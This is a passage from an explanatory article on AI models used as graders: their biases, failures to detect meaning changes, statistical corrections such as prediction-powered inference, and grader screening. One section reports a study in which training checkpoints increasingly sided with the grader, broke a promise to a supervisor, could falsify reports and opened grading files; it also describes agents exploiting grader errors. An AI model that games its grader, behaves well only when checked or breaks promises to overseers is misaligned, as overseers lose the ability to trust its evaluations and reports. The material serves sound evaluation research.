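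The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average, regardless of who had made them. All ten graders scored these selections higher.

A developer can avoid this effect by removing author labels from the grading prompt. Model names may matter less, since revealing them in Ansari and colleagues' study weakened self-preference by only 0.09 places. But names can carry a reputation that affects scores. Chae and colleagues cite one study in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. In another study they cite, graders preferred work attributed to an expert over the same kind of work attributed to a person or a model.

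These experiments don't test citations, but a grader that can't open a source can judge it by little except how authoritative it looks. Graders should therefore check the source, as the citation graders described earlier do. They should also check statements in the output about its own quality, as the self-evaluations in He and colleagues' training runs and the false success reports in Lù and colleagues' study showed.

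### Formatting

Formatting used to have a large effect on reward models, which are graders used mostly in training that often return only a number. RM-Bench tests them with answers in several styles, and in its hard comparisons the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues, cited earlier on redundant rubrics, report that one older 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly in 91.8% of the easy comparisons but only 44.8% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Their own 14-billion-parameter grader, which writes a rubric first, scored 90.9% on the easy comparisons and 83.4% on the hard ones.

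People's votes also correlate with surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to predict preferences from features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This weakens high agreement with those votes as evidence that a grader has judged the substance.

### Does the grader notice the change that matters?

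Chen and colleagues measured how often a grader keeps its verdict after a harmless edit and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that alters the correct answer. They measured both because a grader could ignore formatting, length and tone perfectly by giving every output the same score.

Seven grader models had to judge whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers edited one feature of a claim at a time, and three people independently decided whether the new version claimed more than the evidence allowed. The results include only edits whose intended effect a majority of the three confirmed. The table shows how often the models changed their verdict. The examples adapt the edits to the board briefing.

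| Edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Should not change the verdict* | | |
| Different format | A sentence becomes a bullet point | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | "fell" becomes "declined" | 5.3% |
| Clauses reordered | "In Europe" moves to the start | 8.4% |
| *Should change the verdict* | | |
| Stronger quantifier | "some routes" becomes "most routes" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a new area | "road freight" becomes "road and sea freight" | 44.5% |
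| Condition removed | "when fuel prices rose" disappears | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | "reduced" becomes "sharply reduced" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | 21.0% |

Overall, the graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the important ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to important edits, at 56.1%. The graders detected edits that made a claim cover more cases (38.3%) more often than edits that made it sound more certain (26.2%).

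These graders often failed to penalise confidence that the evidence didn't support. A board would draw different conclusions from "freight costs may have reduced margins" and "freight costs reduced margins", but the graders gave both versions in such pairs the same verdict about four times out of five. This doesn't show that graders reward a confident tone.

The seven graders were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The results also depend on the cut-offs applied to the graders' numerical scores. The researchers chose cut-offs at which each grader's verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. Lower cut-offs would catch more of the important changes but raise more false alarms. The researchers excluded two kinds of harmless edit that added words because the human annotators disagreed about whether those edits changed the meaning.

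Length and formatting seem to have lost much of their influence on recent graders, and the best graders are now close to neutral on the order of answers. But in tests from the second half of 2026, graders still favored their own model's output and were swayed by author labels and unsupported confidence.

### When the score becomes a reward

Developers also use graders in reinforcement learning. The model being trained produces many outputs, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Any gap between the score and real quality affects what the model learns.

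Suppose a score is the sum of an output's quality q and the grader's error e, and the two are independent and normally distributed. An output that scores d points above average is then better than average by an expected

d × V(q) / [V(q) + V(e)]

where V is the variance. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, an output that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.

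Training an agent on a grader's scores can make the grader's errors larger, because training changes the outputs being graded. If a grader doesn't detect missing hedges but does reward short, direct sentences, an agent can raise its score by deleting every "may" from a briefing, which makes the briefing less accurate.

Scores from a training reward and an independent grader can diverge, as they did when Pyatkin and colleagues used code checks as the reward. A rubric grader can assess more of the answer than those checks did, but it adds its own errors. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit such errors sooner, though they didn't test this.

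### Siding with the grader

A model trained this way might learn to do good work or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their grader to tell the two apart.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

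gap = logit(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when leadership prefers them)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, whether it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When two of those other parties conflicted, the checkpoints' tendency to side with one over the other changed much less.

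Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

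The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logit scale. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make the model mostly keep its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

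The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. It also comes from only one training run, which didn't include safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient.

If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to check, its evaluation score may overstate how well it behaves when nobody is checking.

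### Defences

The simplest precaution is to evaluate an agent with a different grader from the one that trained it, preferably from another company. A panel of graders can help further. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's work from 20 to 4.2. The bias didn't disappear, partly because graders share some mistakes. Even on tests that every model's code had failed, the five graders' wrong verdicts coincided more often than by chance.

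Developers can also keep some criteria out of training and use them only for evaluation. If an agent improves on the training criteria but not on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the rubric rather than the task. The criteria stay hidden only if the agent can't access the grading files. On some tests, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened such files in up to a third of runs. A model can still guess what a grader is likely to reward, but hidden criteria make it harder to tailor the work to particular items.

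Correct reference answers reduce the effect of a grader's biases. For work like the briefing, developers also need people to review samples throughout training without seeing the grader's scores. If the training grader passes 60% of briefings before training and 85% afterwards, while people pass 58% and then 60%, the grader's scores have risen with almost no improvement in the briefings.

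## Calibrating a grader and correcting its scores

When people review a sample of the agent's work, they may find that the grader's scores are too high or too low. With enough human labels, a developer can estimate how often the grader errs in each direction and adjust the scores to correct for those errors.

### Collecting the labels

*AI Evals*, a guide based on a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends reading outputs before writing a detailed rubric. It suggests reviewing about 100 varied transcripts and making notes on at least the first 30 without a model's help, because its suggestions can bias the reader. People's standards also change as they read. For example, someone may notice only after reading several refund conversations that an agent can follow the policy and still frustrate customers.

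For the board briefing, the rest of the procedure could look like this.

1. Draw a random sample of briefings that the agent wrote for real requests.
2. Ask two people who know what directors need to label each briefing on each criterion. They see neither the grader's verdicts nor each other's.
3. Have them discuss and settle their disagreements. If they often disagree on one criterion, rewrite it and label it again.
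4. Divide the labelled briefings at random into a development set and a test set.
5. Compare the grader with the labels on the development set, and revise its prompt and rubric.
6. Run the finished grader on the test set and report the result.

Using a single expert is cheaper, and *AI Evals* recommends starting with one, but then you can't tell how often a second expert would disagree. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

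The test set has to stay untouched because a prompt revised to fix particular mistakes will look better on those cases than on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers it cheating even to look informally at disagreements and then make a small change to the prompt. If the developer revises the grader after it does badly on the test set, the next test needs new labels.

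The labeled sample must include enough failures. If 95% of the briefings are good, a random sample of 100 contains about five bad ones. If a grader catches four of those five, its estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure, with 40% to 45% of them in each of the two sets. If possible, each set should have 30 to 50 passes and as many fails. With that split, even 30 of each per set requires more than 130 labels.

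Labeling a larger random sample will find more failures, and so will adding tasks on which the agent often fails, although the grader's error rates may be different on those tasks. Both methods are safer than labeling outputs that the grader marked as failures. That sample would contain the bad outputs the grader caught and few of those it missed, which makes the grader look better than it is.

Each criterion needs its own accuracy check. A grader that is right 98% of the time on nine criteria and 50% of the time on a tenth, "No investment advice", has an average accuracy of 93%, which hides that it is useless on the tenth.

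The developer must also repeat the check when the grader, the agent or the kind of task changes. A new grader is the easiest case because the developer can run it on the same labelled outputs, though after many such runs the grader will in effect be tuned to them. A new agent or kind of task needs new labels, because the mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

### Recovering the true pass rate

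Balanced accuracy is the average of **sensitivity**, the share of good outputs that a grader passes, and **specificity**, the share of bad outputs that it fails.

If t is the true share of good outputs, the grader passes some good outputs and some bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The working grader from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Suppose a new version of the agent raises the true share of good briefings from 40% to 70%.

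| True rate | Good briefings passed | Bad briefings passed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 48% |
| 70% | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 69% |

The 30-point improvement appears as 21 points. Most of the distortion is in the first score, because an agent that writes more bad briefings gives the grader more chances to pass one by mistake. With these error rates, the raw score is correct only when two thirds of the briefings are good. It is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are.

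Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old version, this is (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 40%. For the new one, it is 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to grader models. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

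### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The formula recovers 40% and 70% exactly because the example assumes that the developer knows the grader's error rates. In practice, these come from a limited number of labels, which adds uncertainty. If the grader scores n outputs without labels, and people have labelled g good and b bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/g + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

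where p is the observed rate and t the corrected one. Suppose the grader passes 69% of 1,000 new briefings, and that people labelled 100 others, of which 70 were good and 30 bad. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00063 and 0.00048. Their sum divided by 0.49 is 0.0027, so the standard error is 0.052. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 60% to 80%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment for limited samples, which widens it to between 59% and 81%.

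Grading another million briefings would hardly narrow the corrected interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. The 100 labels alone also give an estimate of 70%, with a slightly narrower interval of 61% to 79%, so in this example the developer would do better to use the labels alone.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to beat using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Just above that threshold, the correction helps only when the true rate is near 50%. They tested seven graders on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

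### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the labels only to measure the grader's errors and ignores what they show directly about the agent. Prediction-powered inference uses both. The basic estimator is

true rate ≈ grader's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (people's pass rate − grader's pass rate) on the labelled outputs

In the example, the grader passes 69% of the unlabelled briefings. It passes 69 of the labelled ones and people pass 70, so the estimate is 69% + 1% = 70%. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, or the difference measured on them won't apply to the rest.

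A tuned version, PPI++, adjusts how much the grader counts:

true rate ≈ people's pass rate on the labelled outputs + λ × (grader's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − its pass rate on the labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely those verdicts follow people's, and is about 0.62 here. The table shows each method's result for the example.

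| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 69% | ± 2.9 points |
| Correction formula | 70% | ± 10.2 |
| Human labels alone | 70% | ± 9.0 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 70% | ± 7.6 |
| Tuned version | 70% | ± 6.7 |

The raw grades look the most precise because their interval doesn't account for the grader's errors. For the old version of the agent, the same method would give 48% ± 3.1 points, an interval that excludes the true 40%.

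Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = L / [1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N)]

where L is the number of labels, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. In the example, ρ² is about 0.48, so the 100 labels are worth about 178. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a grader with less than 0.2 not worth using. He also suggests at least 30 labels for each agent or condition, and his software refuses to calculate a correction from fewer than 15.

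Thirty labels won't give a precise answer, however. Even with unlimited grades, a developer would need about 170 labels with the tuned method, or 350 with the correction formula, to get within 5 points of the true rate in the example. Comparing two agents takes more labels. With 100 labels for each and true rates near 70%, the tuned method measures the difference to within about 9.5 points, so it would probably miss an improvement of 5 points.

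### A test on real votes

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They treated a random 10% as labelled, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 900 of the repetitions.

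The intervals from raw grades never contained the true rate for three of the six combinations of grader and rival model. For one other combination they nearly always did, because the grader's errors happened to cancel out. The tuned method's intervals contained the true rate close to 90% of the time for every combination, and averaged 27 to 30 points wide. The correction formula's intervals always contained the true rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide out of a possible 100.

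This is good evidence against reporting raw grades, but weaker evidence for using a grader at all. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample would alone give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The graders apparently added nothing, probably because they predicted the votes poorly. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1 and perfect prediction would give 2.

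### When a correction makes things worse

A grader's error rates can differ between agents, so correcting every agent's score with rates measured on one agent can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose two agents each write 50% good briefings. On the first agent's work, the grader passes 90% of good briefings and fails 80% of bad ones. The second agent writes so fluently that the grader fails only 60% of its bad briefings, though it still passes 90% of the good ones. The grader therefore passes 55% of the first agent's briefings and 65% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 50% and 64%, which increases the second agent's false lead from 10 points to 14.

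The formula magnifies this kind of mismatch because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. If a grader is right 55% of the time on both good and bad work, J is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has an answer key, so the true difference between them is known. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

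| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the resulting interval excluded the right answer. Even the tuned method, which had separate labels for each model, overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

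Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each agent and reporting the difference with an interval. Passing this check doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the two values of J didn't clearly differ and the models were practically tied, yet the shared formula still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead. When the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

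High agreement with people doesn't prevent the problem either. Arawjo had a panel of six models grade 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics that trained raters had scored about equally. The panel's weighted kappa on 120 labelled essays was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". Yet a standard test on the panel's grades showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the panel had scored one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 too low. After a prediction-powered correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays to label, the corrected test gave a false positive 3.7% of the time.

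Old labels can bias prediction-powered inference even if the grader's error rates never change. Suppose all the labels come from the old version of the briefing agent, where the grader passed 48% of outputs and people passed 40%. The method therefore subtracts 8 points from the grader's pass rate. For the new version, this lowers the grader's 69% to 61%, when the true rate is 70%. The correction formula would give 70%, because it takes only the grader's error rates from the old labels. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason when the share of good work differs between the labelled outputs and those being scored. The safest choice is to label a fresh random sample from each agent, which supports either method.

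### Sending doubtful cases to people

These corrections fix the average but don't change the individual wrong verdicts. If individual briefings matter, people have to review some of them, and they will fix more mistakes by reviewing the ones the grader is most likely to have got wrong. Suppose a grader makes 130 mistakes on 1,000 briefings, and 80 of those mistakes are in 200 briefings that the developer can identify as doubtful. Reviewing those 200 would fix 80 mistakes, while reviewing 200 at random would fix about 26.

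Simple signs that a score is doubtful include an "Unknown" verdict, repeated votes that differ, and disagreement between graders from different companies. A developer with enough labels can also train a model to predict the grader's mistakes. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate predictor for every combination of grader, task and quality being graded. Each predictor learns from examples labeled by whether the grader's score was close to an expert's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) takes a similar approach to chatbot comparisons, on which GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences. The paper's predictor uses only the prompt and the two answers to estimate whether the grader and a person would choose the same answer.

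None of this catches a mistake that the grader makes confidently, as Im's grader often did. People should therefore also review a random sample of the verdicts that look safe.

The statistical correction also requires that sample, because doubtful cases contain more errors than the rest and a correction based on them alone would be too large. The developer can give every output a known chance of review and divide each correction by that chance. If people review all the doubtful briefings and one in 20 of the others, each mistake they find among the others counts 20 times. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer extensions of prediction-powered inference for cases where earlier results influence which outputs get labels.

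### Screening graders before labels exist

Expert time is limited, so it would help to rule out bad graders before asking experts for labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026). They tried it on a model that coaches dental hygiene students. Two small models, each trained on three amounts of data, wrote 1,200 responses. Five grader models scored the responses on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and hallucination. Three of the graders could run on the institution's own computers, and two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

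The procedure has six stages:

1. Decide which qualities a model can grade, and leave the rest to code.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare the local graders with the commercial ones.
4. Test whether graders favour their own model family.
5. Check whether the choice between the coaching models depends on the grader.
6. Compare the remaining graders with experts who haven't seen their scores.

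The second stage found problems that average scores would not reveal. In four of the six sets, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions. One coaching model had produced 35 responses that ran on until they were cut off, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. The local grader Granite-4.2-30B gave these almost the same relevance score as normal responses, 0.979 compared with 0.992.

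In the third stage, a local grader passed for a quality if its rank correlation with the commercial graders wasn't clearly lower than their correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each passed for six of the seven qualities, and Granite passed for one. No grader showed clear favouritism. In the fifth stage, the coaching models showed no supported difference, though one scored better in 29 of 35 comparisons.

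DeShong and colleagues haven't carried out the sixth stage, so nobody knows whether any of these graders is accurate. A model wrote all the training and reference material, and no expert checked it. The commercial graders are also a weak baseline, since they correlated with each other at only 0.34 for safety and 0.58 at best. Finding no difference between a local grader and the commercial ones doesn't show that it is equally good, and a grader more accurate than both commercial models could fail because it disagrees with them.

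On the 400 responses from the coaching models trained on the most data, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 hallucinations that no other grader flagged, while the other four graders each had between 2 and 15 such flags. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been too strict, or it may have caught errors that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these cases in the expert review.
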